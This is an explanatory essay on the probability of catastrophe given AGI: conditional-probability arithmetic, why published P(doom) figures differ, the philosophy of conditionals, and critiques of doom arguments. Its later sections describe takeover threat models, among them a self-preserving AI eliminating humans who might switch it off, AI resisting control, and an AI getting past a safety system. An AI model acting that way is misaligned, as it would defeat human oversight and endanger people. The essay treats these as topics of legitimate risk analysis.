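# The probability of catastrophe given that AGI exists

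## The question, its terms and the arithmetic of conditional probability

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Definitions differ in detail, which affects any estimate of its danger. The stated goal of the leading AI companies is to build AI "general enough to do anything a human can do", according to *The Problem* (2024) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of such systems. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short, because an AGI could do AI research and help build its successors.

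Some researchers think that such systems could destroy humanity. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) divides their fears into two kinds. People might turn very capable AI into a weapon, or they might lose control of it. Alignment research addresses the loss of control by trying to make an AI system's goals compatible with human interests. This is hard partly because developers train modern systems instead of writing out their goals line by line, and training can leave a system with goals that nobody chose. Here, "doom" means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, though other writers define it differently.

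P(doom) is shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability of doom from AI. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have coined the term in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss reasoning and AI. It spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4, and by October 2026 *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) described it as "suddenly mainstream". The immediate cause of its new prominence was a post by Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who wrote that AI could kill all humans. He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (quoted in Shendruk, 2026, *Stop trusting the extinction math*).

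Estimates of this probability are degrees of belief, because nobody can rerun the century many times and count the disasters. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose own estimate is 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who offers one is "just making a wild guess". Critics such as Shendruk object that no data support the figures, which is largely true. Arithmetic can't supply the data, but it can show whether a person's guesses are consistent with each other and clarify what each guess is about.

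P(doom) combines the question of whether anyone will build AGI with the question of what would happen if someone did. One person may have a low P(doom) because they think AGI would be safe, and another because they think AGI is impossible. The conditional probability of doom given AGI addresses only the second question.

### Conditional probability as a ratio

Mathematicians write this quantity P(doom|AGI) and read it aloud as "the probability of doom given AGI". The vertical bar stands for "given". To its right is the condition, which one supposes to be true; to its left is the event whose probability one wants. The definition is a ratio:

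P(doom|AGI) = P(doom and AGI) / P(AGI)

The numerator is the probability that AGI arrives and doom follows. Dividing by P(AGI) discards every future without AGI and rescales the rest so their probabilities add up to 100%. The ratio is defined only if P(AGI) is greater than zero.

A forecaster considers 1,000 possible futures equally likely. AGI arrives in 600 of them, and in 120 of those AI destroys humanity. P(doom|AGI) is then 120 out of 600, or 20%, while the unconditional risk from AI is 120 out of 1,000, or 12%. The numerator is the same in both fractions, but the first denominator includes only the futures with AGI and the second includes all of them.

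Multiplying both sides of the definition by P(AGI) gives the form that forecasters use most:

P(doom and AGI) = P(AGI) × P(doom|AGI) = 60% × 20% = 12%

Since P(AGI) cannot exceed 100%, the conditional probability is never smaller than the product. The two are equal only when AGI is certain to arrive or the risk is zero. The conditional probability also cannot be worked out from the product alone. A second forecaster might give AGI a 20% chance of arriving and a 60% chance of destroying humanity if it does. That forecaster also reports 12%, but thinks AGI is three times as dangerous as the first forecaster does.

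### Adding the futures without AGI

Humanity could also suffer a catastrophe without AGI. In *P(doom | no AGI) > 0*, the LessWrong writer hadad (2026) imagines a world that has permanently stopped all AI development. Biologists might still learn to make mirror life within 10 to 20 years. These are organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the natural ones, and existing immune systems might fail to fight them. A terrorist group or a rogue state might release them a few years later. Nuclear war also remains possible. In hadad's view, it probably would not end humanity by itself, but it could leave the survivors much more vulnerable to the next disaster.

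Suppose catastrophes of this sort destroy humanity in 10 of the 400 futures without AGI. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that AI is the only thing that could destroy humanity in the other 600.

| | Doom | No doom | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | 120 | 480 | 600 |
| AGI does not arrive | 10 | 390 | 400 |
| Total | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

The overall probability of doom is an average of the risk in the two rows, weighted by how likely each row is. This is the law of total probability:

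P(doom) = P(doom|AGI) × P(AGI) + P(doom|no AGI) × P(no AGI)

= 20% × 60% + 2.5% × 40% = 12% + 1% = 13%

In this equation, "doom" covers catastrophes from every cause. In debates about AI, P(doom) usually means only the risk from AI, which is 12% in the example. The example assumes that AI can destroy humanity only once AGI exists. If someone could cause a catastrophe with a weaker AI system, for example by using it to design a lethal pathogen, that risk would belong in the bottom row, and the total risk from AI would be larger than P(AGI) × P(doom|AGI).

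Swapping the terms around the bar gives a different probability. P(AGI|doom), the probability that AGI had arrived given that doom occurred, is 120 out of 130 in the table, or about 92%. If humanity dies in the next five years, hadad writes, AGI will "almost certainly" be the cause. This claim is also conditional on doom, so it is compatible with a very low P(doom|AGI). If the AI disasters in the table were cut from 120 to 12 and the others from 10 to 1, AGI would still account for about 92% of the disasters, but P(doom|AGI) would fall from 20% to 2%.

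### Toby Ord's one in ten

The best-known estimate calculated by multiplying probabilities comes from Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, at one in six. AI was the largest contributor, at one in ten. In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord explains how he reached the one in ten. He sees "about a 50% chance" that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century and, if they do, "only an 80% chance that we manage to survive that transition" with humans still in charge of their future. That leaves a 20% chance of failure, and 50% × 20% = 10%.

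Ord supports the even odds on arrival with the typical view of AI experts, polls of the public, and personal knowledge of the field. The 20% rests mainly on the views of people who work on alignment, who find the problem extremely difficult and are not very hopeful about it. Ord would accept as a starting point any chance between 5% and 95% that humans are no longer in charge once a more intelligent system exists, and sees no reason to start near zero and demand proof. With even odds on arrival, that range gives an overall risk of 2.5% to 47.5%.

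Ord writes in the book that each of its estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, and says in the interview that a critic who put the AI risk at 2% would not be so far away. One such critic might share Ord's 50% probability of AGI this century but put P(doom|AGI) at 4%. Another might share Ord's 20% for P(doom|AGI) but put the probability of AGI this century at 10%. Progress in alignment research would bear on Ord's disagreement with the first critic, and progress in AI capabilities on the disagreement with the second.

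The total can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. A reader who accepted both of Ord's factors in 2020 may since have become 90% sure that AGI will arrive this century. If that reader keeps the conditional risk at 20%, their P(doom) rises from 10% to 18%, even though they have learned nothing about whether AGI would be dangerous.

Ord's one in ten also covers existential catastrophes in which humans survive. Ord says that an AI which went badly wrong might not want to kill everyone, since humans could be the most interesting thing within its reach. It might keep people alive to use for its own purposes, and Ord counts this as an existential catastrophe because their future would be radically curtailed. Wiblin and colleagues nonetheless list an estimate of AI "causing human extinction" among the episode's topics.

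### Why published figures do not line up

Slips like that are common, and they are one reason why lists of P(doom) figures mislead. People who worry about AI have long complained about this. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, King (2024) lists four meanings of the term: the probability that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, that we die shortly after AGI arrives, given that it does, and that we die shortly after superintelligence arrives, given that it does. King reckons that there are about ten more. The podcaster Lex Fridman, for instance, apparently means the chance that AI kills us at any time in the indefinite future. One reader asked whether the number should include catastrophes unrelated to AI, and King agreed that this was another source of confusion. In the table above, this choice accounts for the difference between 12% and 13%.

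Each meaning calls for a different argument. Someone who doubts that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can ever become AGI has good grounds to reject a high probability of catastrophe in the next decade, but that doubt has no direct bearing on how dangerous AGI would be if engineers reached it by another route. People who haven't settled which figure they are discussing can argue at length about language models when they actually disagree about alignment.

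Hubinger's estimate and one by Paul Christiano, a former head of research at the US AI Safety Institute, appear on the same list but measure very different things. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is the probability that all humans die in the ten years from September 2026. It isn't conditional on AGI, so a future in which nobody builds AGI before 2036 counts as safe. In 2023, Christiano put the probability that humanity will have irreversibly messed up its future "within 10 years of building powerful AI" at about 50%. Those ten years begin whenever powerful AI exists, and the estimate excludes futures without it. It also covers a broader outcome than extinction, which Christiano put at about 20%.

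Much of the apparent fivefold disagreement between estimates of 10% and 50% may come from wording. Suppose, for illustration, that Hubinger gave AGI even odds of arriving within the decade and thought that only AGI could kill everyone. More than 10% overall would then mean more than 20% given AGI, which is about where Christiano put extinction. If Hubinger instead thought AGI was nearly certain to arrive, the conditional figure would be only a little above the overall one, and some real disagreement might remain. Hubinger's number alone is not enough to tell which case applies.

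The ambiguity matters little when a forecaster is confident that AGI will arrive. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, sees "about a 50% chance we all die" as a result of people building AI more intelligent than themselves. The estimate isn't stated as conditional, but it is easy to read as the probability of catastrophe once such AI exists. In the interview *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, Irving expects full superintelligence in roughly two to three years, so the two readings nearly coincide. With a 95% chance of arrival, for example, an unconditional 50% corresponds to a conditional 53%. Ord gives even odds of arrival, so the conditional probability is twice the unconditional one.

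News coverage tends to add to the confusion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) puts Hinton's 10–20% next to a 25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hinton's figure is for human extinction, while Amodei's is for things going "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes that people would survive. Time frames also change. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" and soon afterwards paraphrases it as a chance that AI will destroy us by 2030, which shortens the period from ten years to about four and makes the claim much stronger.

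King advises dropping the term altogether. A less drastic remedy is to state the condition, the period and the outcome alongside the number, or to make separate statements about arrival and consequences, as MIRI does. Its research scientists would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. They also hold that if smarter-than-human AI arrives this decade, the result will be "an unprecedented catastrophe". That forecast applies only to arrival this decade, so it does not cover what would follow if such AI first appeared in 2045.

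## Why futures without AGI do not answer the question

If smarter-than-human AI never appears, events will neither confirm nor refute MIRI's warning, because nobody will have seen what such AI does. Yet people often answer such warnings with reasons to expect a future without AGI. For example, language models may be unable to recognise what they cannot do and learn to do it, so AGI would require an invention nobody has made. Governments may ban the work, or civilisation may collapse first. These are non-arrival scenarios, meaning futures in which nobody builds AGI within the period considered.

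Any of them might come true, but they are poor replies to someone who thinks AGI would be dangerous. The objection to using them in this way runs as follows:

1. The claim in dispute is about what AGI would do if it existed.
2. A non-arrival scenario contains no AGI, so nothing that happens in it shows what AGI would do.
3. Evidence for non-arrival makes futures with AGI less likely, but it reduces the ones that end in doom and the ones that end well by the same proportion.
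4. So evidence for non-arrival lowers P(AGI) and leaves the claim in dispute untouched.

Premise 3 is the one that can fail. In the earlier example of 1,000 futures, AGI arrived in 600 and destroyed humanity in 120 of those. Suppose the forecaster learns of a serious technical obstacle and now expects AGI in only 60 futures. If the obstacle removes good and bad AGI futures evenly, 12 of the remaining 60 end in doom. The overall risk from AI has dropped from 12% to 1.2%, but P(doom|AGI) is still 20%. Bayes' rule gives the exact condition for this, with E standing for the new evidence:

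P(doom|AGI and E) = P(doom|AGI) × P(E|AGI and doom) / P(E|AGI)

The fraction on the right equals 1 if E is as likely in the AGI futures that end in doom as in AGI futures generally. For some evidence about arrival, such as a sign that AGI will come late and by a different technical route, the two likelihoods differ. Such evidence affects the danger through what it implies about the AGI that eventually arrives. A lower probability of AGI still has no effect by itself.

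### "No AGI, or doom"

On one reading of "if", futures without AGI do count. Logic textbooks treat "if A, then B" as false when A is true and B is false, and as true in every other case. Logicians call this the material conditional, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* traces it to Philo of Megara, in ancient Greece. On this reading, "if AGI, doom" means "no AGI, or doom", which is true in every future without AGI, including those in which humanity flourishes.

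A forecaster might give AGI a 20% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of causing doom if it does. The probabilities are then 2% for AGI with doom, 18% for AGI without doom and 80% for no AGI. Read as a material conditional, "if AGI, doom" is true in every future without AGI, so its probability is 80% + 2% = 82%. For the same reason, the probability of "if AGI, no doom" is 80% + 18% = 98%. The forecaster seems confident of two opposite things, and the figures add up to 180%, because both count the 80% of futures without AGI. The figures are also nearly useless as measures of danger. If the forecaster raised the chance of doom given AGI from 10% to 90%, the first figure would rise only from 82% to 98%.

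The next table keeps P(doom|AGI) at 10% and changes only the chance of arrival.

| P(AGI) | AGI and doom | No AGI, or doom | P(doom\|AGI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 19% | 10% |
| 20% | 2% | 82% | 10% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 98.2% | 10% |

The material conditional "if AGI, doom" becomes more likely to be true as AGI becomes less likely. Someone who is almost sure that AGI will never arrive would therefore have to be almost sure that the conditional is true, which is not what AGI sceptics mean.

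The same thing happens with ordinary subjects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) describes Sue, who will probably not get a job offer and would probably accept one. If there is a 90% chance of no offer and a 10% chance that Sue would decline an offer, the material conditional "if they offer Sue the job, Sue will decline" is 91% likely to be true. An example from the philosopher David Lewis is closer to the dispute about AGI. Someone points to delicious, harmless mushrooms and tells a friend, "You won't eat those and live." The friend leaves them alone, so the statement is true. In the same way, if nobody ever builds AGI, "nobody will build AGI and live" will be true however harmless AGI would have been.

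The philosopher Paul Grice defended the material reading by pointing out that a statement can be true and still misleading, as the remark about the mushrooms is. But the problem also arises for beliefs that nobody states. A person who privately expects the friend to leave the mushrooms alone can still reasonably disbelieve that eating them would be fatal. The material reading works well in mathematics, where proofs leave no doubt. It would also give the right probability for a forecaster who was completely certain that AGI would bring doom, since the material conditional and the conditional probability would both be 100%. The two can differ when the forecaster is uncertain, and most published estimates of AI risk are uncertain.

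### Called-off bets

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti saw that probability needed a different notion of the conditional. *Discovering Early de Finetti's Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals* (Baratgin, 2021) brought to light a manuscript of September 1928 in which he imagines someone who bets that a coin will show heads if thrown, and then does not throw it. The material conditional is true, yet the gambler "could not claim to have won the bet". In a 1932 lecture in Trieste, de Finetti gave the example of a football bet that is void if the match is a draw. Such a bet can be won, lost or void, and the conditional it is about can correspondingly be true, false or indeterminate.

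A bet on doom given AGI would work the same way, though only as a thought experiment, since nobody could collect the winnings after an extinction. The gambler wins if AGI arrives and doom follows, loses if AGI arrives and doom does not follow, and gets the stake back if AGI never arrives. In the running example, the chances of these outcomes are 2%, 18% and 80% respectively. Someone who predicts that AGI will never arrive is predicting a refund, and could hold any view about who would win if the bet went ahead.

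De Finetti also used called-off bets to derive the formula for conditional probability, in a Paris lecture published in 1937. The derivation assumes only that a sensible person will not accept prices that guarantee a loss. Suppose a ticket that pays £100 if AGI arrives and doom follows costs £2, and tickets that pay out if AGI never arrives cost 80p per pound of payout. How much should someone pay for a ticket that pays £100 if AGI arrives and doom follows, but refunds its price if AGI never arrives?

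The answer is £10, because £10 buys the same payouts as that ticket. A gambler can spend £2 on the first kind of ticket and £8 on a bet that pays £10 if AGI does not arrive. Together they pay £100 if AGI arrives and doom follows, nothing if AGI arrives without doom, and £10, matching the refund, if AGI does not arrive. A gambler who paid £12 for the conditional ticket would be overpaying, since the seller could cover every outcome for £11.60 and keep 40p. The fair price of £10 for a £100 payout implies a probability of 10%, which is 2% divided by 20%.

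The probability that AGI arrives does not affect this price. If AGI became half as likely but the danger it would pose stayed the same, the £2 ticket would cost £1 and the £8 cover would cost £9, so the total would still be £10.

A bet that will probably end in a refund can still be a bad one. Adams (1965), in *The Logic of Conditionals*, considered a bet that if China won the race to the moon, it would grow rice there. The bet was unlikely to lose, because China was unlikely to get there first, but it was even less likely to win. Adams proposed that a conditional bet is justified if it is much more likely to win than to lose, however likely the refund may be. In the running example, a bet on doom given AGI has an 18% chance of losing and a 2% chance of winning, so it is nine times as likely to lose as to win.

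### Supposing that AGI exists

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey described the reasoning behind such bets in 1929. When two people argue about whether q will happen if p does, and neither knows whether p is true, they add p "hypothetically to their stock of knowledge" and then argue about q. Philosophers call this the Ramsey test. In the AGI debate, it means that both sides suppose AGI exists and use everything else they believe to work out what would happen. Someone who objects that AGI will never exist may be right, but is disputing p, which both sides were meant to suppose.

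Adams uses an example to show that a forecast of whether something will happen can be a poor guide to what would follow if it did. John sends a telegram promising to be on the 10 o'clock plane or, failing that, on the 2 o'clock. The reader of the telegram can be confident that John will be on the 10 o'clock plane, and equally confident that it is wrong to say, "If John misses the 10 o'clock, he'll be on the 11 o'clock." Someone who doubts that AGI will exist likewise needs separate reasons for an opinion about what would happen if it did.

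For someone completely certain that AGI is impossible, the probability of catastrophe given AGI is undefined, because the denominator of the ratio is zero. Ramsey also noticed that to a person who is sure that p is false, asking what happens if p means nothing except as a question about "what follows from certain laws or hypothesis". Such a person can still discuss what AGI would have done, but that is a different question and may have a different answer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates, one can believe that if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did, yet doubt that if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have. In practice, few people are completely certain that AGI is impossible, and even a one-in-a-thousand chance of AGI is enough to define the ratio.

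Adams turned Ramsey's suggestion into a theory of "if". Adams's thesis is that the probability of "if A, then B" is the conditional probability of B given A. *Ramsey's Lost Counterfactual* quotes the passage from a 1975 book in which Adams makes this the "fundamental assumption". In the running example, the thesis makes "if AGI arrives, doom will follow" 10% likely and "if AGI arrives, doom will not follow" 90% likely. Unlike 82% and 98%, these figures add up to 100% and reflect what the forecaster thinks about AGI.

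In 1976 Lewis proved that the conditional probability cannot in general be the probability that some statement is true. Suppose the probability of a statement S always equals P(doom|AGI), even as people learn new things. Someone who learned that doom will happen would have to give S a probability of 100%, or 0% if they learned that it will not. The probability of S before they learn either is the average of these two values, weighted by the chance of each case, which is P(doom). But then P(doom|AGI) would always equal P(doom), so supposing that AGI exists would never change anyone's estimate of the probability of doom. Lewis called this a triviality result, and closed some loopholes in the argument in *Probabilities of Conditionals II*.

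Philosophers still disagree about what follows for Adams's thesis. Fitelson (2019), in *How to model the probabilities of conditionals*, replies that Lewis's argument holds a rule for rational belief to too strict a standard, so it gives no reason to reject the thesis. Sikorski (2022), in *Rethinking the Acceptability and Probability of Indicative Conditionals*, argues that experiments on how people judge conditionals do not support the thesis well. Both disputes are about what "if" means in English. P(doom|AGI) is a ratio of two ordinary probabilities, so it is well defined whichever side is right, and the non-arrival objection depends only on that ratio.

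### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The title of the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional about superintelligence. The full claim, quoted in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), has two qualifications that the title omits. Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone on Earth to die if anyone builds superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques" and relying on "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI".

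This is close to a claim about P(doom|AGI), but a person could accept it and still put P(doom|AGI) lower. AGI might stop short of superintelligence, or researchers might understand AI far better by the time AGI arrives. A small change to a condition can reverse the conclusion. For example, a match will probably light if someone strikes it, but not if they dip it in water first.

The title claims only what would happen if someone built superintelligence. Inside the book, Yudkowsky and Soares also predict that it "will predictably be developed at some point". They point to the plans and profit motives of AI companies, the prospect of AI systems that do AI research, and the absence of any physical law that would keep machines less intelligent than people. They say little about when it will happen. If nobody ever built superintelligence, this prediction would be wrong, but the title's claim would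 be neither confirmed nor refuted, as with de Finetti's coin bet.

Doubts about whether superintelligence will arrive are enough to reject at least one of Yudkowsky's forecasts. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI. Assuming that only superintelligence could do this, the 99.5% is the chance that it arrives in Roose's lifetime multiplied by the chance that it kills him if it does. Neither factor can exceed 100%, so each must be at least 99.5%. A reader who puts the first at 80% can therefore reject the forecast without any opinion about alignment, but has not yet given a reason to reject the title.

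*The statement "IABIED" is true even if the book IABIED is mostly false* (Kendiukhov, 2025) separates three claims about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (IABIED): that the book's arguments are sound, that its title is true, and that governments should shut down the development of superintelligence, as Yudkowsky and Soares recommend. Kendiukhov complains that critics who reject the first claim tend to treat the other two as refuted without explaining why. A bad argument can still have a true conclusion, and a person can favour a drastic precaution without being certain of the danger.

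Kendiukhov also argues that the title would remain true even if more than 95% of the book's specific arguments were wrong, because humanity must solve many hard, independent problems at once. That is harder to accept. If there were 20 such problems, each fatal if unsolved, and humanity had a 90% chance of solving each, it would solve them all only about 12% of the time, so the risk of doom would be 88%. If 19 of the 20 turned out not to be real problems, the risk would fall to 10%. With nearly all its supporting arguments wrong, the title could still be true only if the few that remained described almost insoluble problems, or if better arguments replaced the wrong ones.

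Kendiukhov's list should include a fourth proposition, the prediction that someone will build superintelligence. People who reject this prediction may see no need for a shutdown, but they can still agree with the title.

Kraus says little about that prediction and mainly disputes the conditional. Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment to designing space probes, nuclear reactors and secure computer systems, where a small error can be fatal and engineers may get no second chance. Kraus replies that such analogies can mislead. The book also likens AI training to natural selection, which gave humans desires it did not select for, such as a taste for ice cream. But evolution had no engineers who could pause it, test the results and make changes. Kraus also questions whether a misaligned superintelligence would succeed in overthrowing humanity, since intelligence is not the same as power and other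 AI systems might be monitoring it.

Kraus's remaining question, about what will happen before superhuman AI exists, combines the two issues. Visible harm from weaker AI might alarm the public so much that governments stopped anyone from building superintelligence, which would be a non-arrival scenario. The same alarm might instead lead companies to use each generation of AI to make the next one safer. Superintelligence would then arrive in a better-prepared world, which is a reason to lower the conditional probability of catastrophe.

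Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* describes Yudkowsky and Soares as believing that AI research will inevitably produce superintelligence and that superintelligence will inevitably kill everyone. This is roughly fair, but only the second claim corresponds to their book's title, and most of the review is also about that claim. The reviewer argues, for instance, that markets already predict and steer the world without anyone fully understanding them, and that they have brought prosperity. A superintelligence would face markets and societies that react to whatever it does, and greater intelligence would not make them fully predictable.

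The review's description of language models as "prediction without steering" is the closest it comes to doubting that superintelligence will arrive. On one interpretation, this means that current methods will never produce a superintelligence that pursues goals, so the situation in the title will not arise. On another, current methods might well produce a superintelligence, but it would be harmless because it would only make predictions. Only the second interpretation contradicts the title. Either way, the factual premise is outdated. The reviewer wrote that the parts of AI agents that set goals and carry out plans rely on traditional programming, but companies now train the language models themselves to plan and act.

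### Bengio's replies to the doubters

Public debates about AI risk can mix doubts that AGI will arrive with doubts that it would be dangerous. *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, addresses them separately. Bengio defines AGI as AI that is at least as good as a human expert at basically any cognitive task, excluding physical work. Some people think AGI is impossible or centuries away, often because they believe AI systems only predict the next word or lack true intelligence. Bengio answers that what matters is what a system can do. He adds that AI's abilities have grown for decades and that there is no scientific reason to think human intelligence is the highest possible.

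This reply implies that some futures that seem to lack AGI actually contain it. Suppose a machine can do the work of any scientist, general or programmer, but a critic insists that it is merely predicting words. By Bengio's definition, AGI exists in that future even if the critic doesn't call it AGI. How dangerous the machine is remains an open question.

Bengio argues that nobody can be sure AGI is many decades away. Most AI researchers, including Bengio, had thought ChatGPT's abilities were decades away. Laws and treaties also take years or decades to put in place, so waiting for certainty would mean starting too late. Bengio conceded at the time that dialogue systems reasoned and planned less well than humans, but that gap has since narrowed a great deal.

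Another group accepts AGI but doubts that superintelligence will follow. Bengio answers that AI would need to match the best humans only at AI research. Companies could then run hundreds of thousands of copies around the clock, which might build superintelligence within months. This argument matters more to the conditional probability than the previous two because it concerns what happens after AGI exists.

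Bengio discusses AGI's motives only when he responds to people who expect it to be kind. An AI that wanted to preserve itself would have a reason to control or eliminate the humans who might switch it off. It could acquire this aim as a side effect of an innocent goal, or someone could give it the aim deliberately. People and countries make deals when neither side can be confident of defeating the other, but a superintelligence might not need a deal. Bengio treats these as plausible dangers that call for precautions, and does not claim to know that they will occur.

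A reader could accept everything Bengio says about the arrival of AGI and still believe that it would be kind. Rapid progress is a reason to raise P(AGI), but it is not evidence that AGI would be dangerous, for the same reason that slow progress is not evidence that it would be safe (premise 3).

### When "AGI is unlikely" is a good answer

Many people who doubt that AGI will arrive are correctly answering a different question. Someone who asks "Will AI kill us?" usually wants a forecast, which should include the chance that AGI never arrives. A forecaster who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of causing catastrophe if it does should answer 2%. Most of the other 98% is the chance that AGI never arrives, so "Probably not, because AGI is unlikely" is a mostly accurate explanation.

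Doubts about whether AGI will arrive also limit the overall estimate of risk from AI. If AGI is the only kind of AI that could destroy humanity, that risk cannot exceed P(AGI). Someone who gives AGI a 20% chance can therefore reject any overall estimate above 20% without studying alignment. This does not make the risk negligible, since AGI might be very dangerous if it did arrive.

People rarely say what will happen if p unless they think p might be true, and Adams notes that a conditional is misleading when the speaker knows that its first half is false. Warning people about AGI therefore implies that AGI is a real possibility. Someone who disagrees may reasonably object that the warning wastes attention or causes needless fear. This is an objection to giving the warning, which could still describe AGI accurately.

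The opposite error is to present a conditional estimate as a forecast. If the forecaster in the running example told a journalist that there was "a 10% chance that AI destroys humanity", the risk would sound five times as large as the forecaster believes it is. Paul Christiano's estimate of about 50%, or 46% before rounding, is easy to misreport in this way because it is conditional on powerful AI existing. A reader who thinks powerful AI has a 50% chance of ever arriving, and otherwise agrees with Christiano, should put the probability that AI ruins humanity's future at 23%.

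## Which paths to survival remain once AGI exists

Someone who puts P(doom|AGI) at 10% is 90% confident that humanity will survive AGI, and it is fair to ask how. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, sort the possible answers. They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, which gives four main survival stories:

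- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight:** extremely powerful AI exists and some of it would destroy humanity, but people reliably detect and disable those systems.

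The plateaus contradict the premise that AI will become extremely powerful. Alignment and oversight accept it and contradict the claim that destruction would follow.

"Extremely powerful" here means able to threaten humanity's survival. Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years, and count extinction as doom, along with a drastic, lasting fall in population and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They do not count a world in which AI governs but leaves people free to run their own lives, though many other writers would call that doom.

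### The case against each story

In a technical plateau, making AI much more capable turns out to be too hard scientifically. One reason to expect this is that intelligence may not be a single quantity that engineers can keep increasing. Cappelen and colleagues respond that AI systems able to do AI research might improve each other faster and faster. They add that disaster may not require superintelligence, because millions of human-level AIs in charge of weapons and much of the economy could be dangerous enough. Sceptics also argue that language models cannot learn to plan, or will run out of human writing to learn from. Such obstacles might hold AI back for decades, but probably not for millennia. If a technical plateau is coming, humanity needs to do very little to avoid catastrophe, and safety researchers can concentrate on lesser harms such as misinformation.

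A ban is difficult for a different reason, which is that AI development is a race. A company or country that drops out gives up the rewards while its rivals go on creating the risk. Cappelen and colleagues think that accidents are one of the more plausible ways to overcome this problem, much as the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships. In their example, a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030, so nobody is alarmed enough to halt research. In 2040 a stronger AI gets past the safety system and destroys humanity. Preventing an accident can therefore remove a warning that might have led to a ban. They recommend "accident leveraging", which means making it more likely that an accident or near miss leads to a ban, but they do not conclude that people should let accidents happen. Even frequent deaths may not lead to a ban. Air pollution kills roughly seven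 million people a year, and governments have not systematically banned the devices that cause it.

Humanity could survive through alignment even if AI is not good, for example if it is interested only in mathematics or leaves for space. The main challenge is that AI systems will need energy and materials that humans also want, and may resist human control. Companies will also train AI workers to help them beat other companies, which will bring those workers into some conflict with humans. Besides technical research, Cappelen and colleagues recommend treating AI systems as partners and giving them rights, so that they have less reason to fight.

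In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) objects that none of this shows that extremely powerful AI would enter *destructive* conflict with humanity. In a reply to their critics, Cappelen and colleagues defend three of their challenges to alignment, including the claim that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones. Svarc's objection still has force, because companies and countries compete for resources and few try to exterminate their rivals. Whether AI would try to exterminate humanity depends on what it would gain and how easily it could win, as well as on whether its goals conflict with ours.

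Oversight has to be extremely reliable because every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch, and small risks add up. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance of humanity being destroyed would be about 10% over a century and 95% over 3,000 years. AI could help to improve the safeguards, but Cappelen and colleagues expect periods in which capabilities advance faster than safeguards, and they expect developers to respond to safe systems by building more powerful ones. This argument depends on the assumption that the risk never dies away. If the 0.1% halved every ten years, the total risk over all future time would be about 2%. Those who rely on oversight should invest in tools that detect and disable misaligned AI.

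### Taking the plateaus out of the estimates

Cappelen and colleagues treat the stories as four layers of protection, all of which must fail for AI to destroy humanity. They estimate the probability of doom by multiplying the chances that each layer fails, given that the previous ones have failed. They illustrate this with several imaginary people. The first four rows of the table show how likely each person thinks a layer is to work if the layers above it have failed.

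| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Doom overall | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.88% | 65.61% |
| *Extremely powerful AI arrives* | *1%* | *25%* | *72%* | *66.5%* | *81%* |
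| *Doom given extremely powerful AI* | *1%* | *25%* | *30%* | *72%* | *81%* |

The two rows in italics are not in *AI Survival Stories*, but follow from its figures. The alignment fan, for example, thinks that both plateaus will fail with a probability of 90% × 80% = 72%. Dividing the overall 21.6% by 72% gives 30%. Multiplying the chances that alignment and oversight fail, 50% × 60%, gives the same answer. (The italic rows match each other for three of the people only because those people give every layer the same chance.)

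Removing the plateaus multiplies the strong optimist's estimate by 100 and the pessimist's by only about 1.2. The factor is one divided by the probability that extremely powerful AI arrives, so it is largest for people who thought a plateau was most likely.

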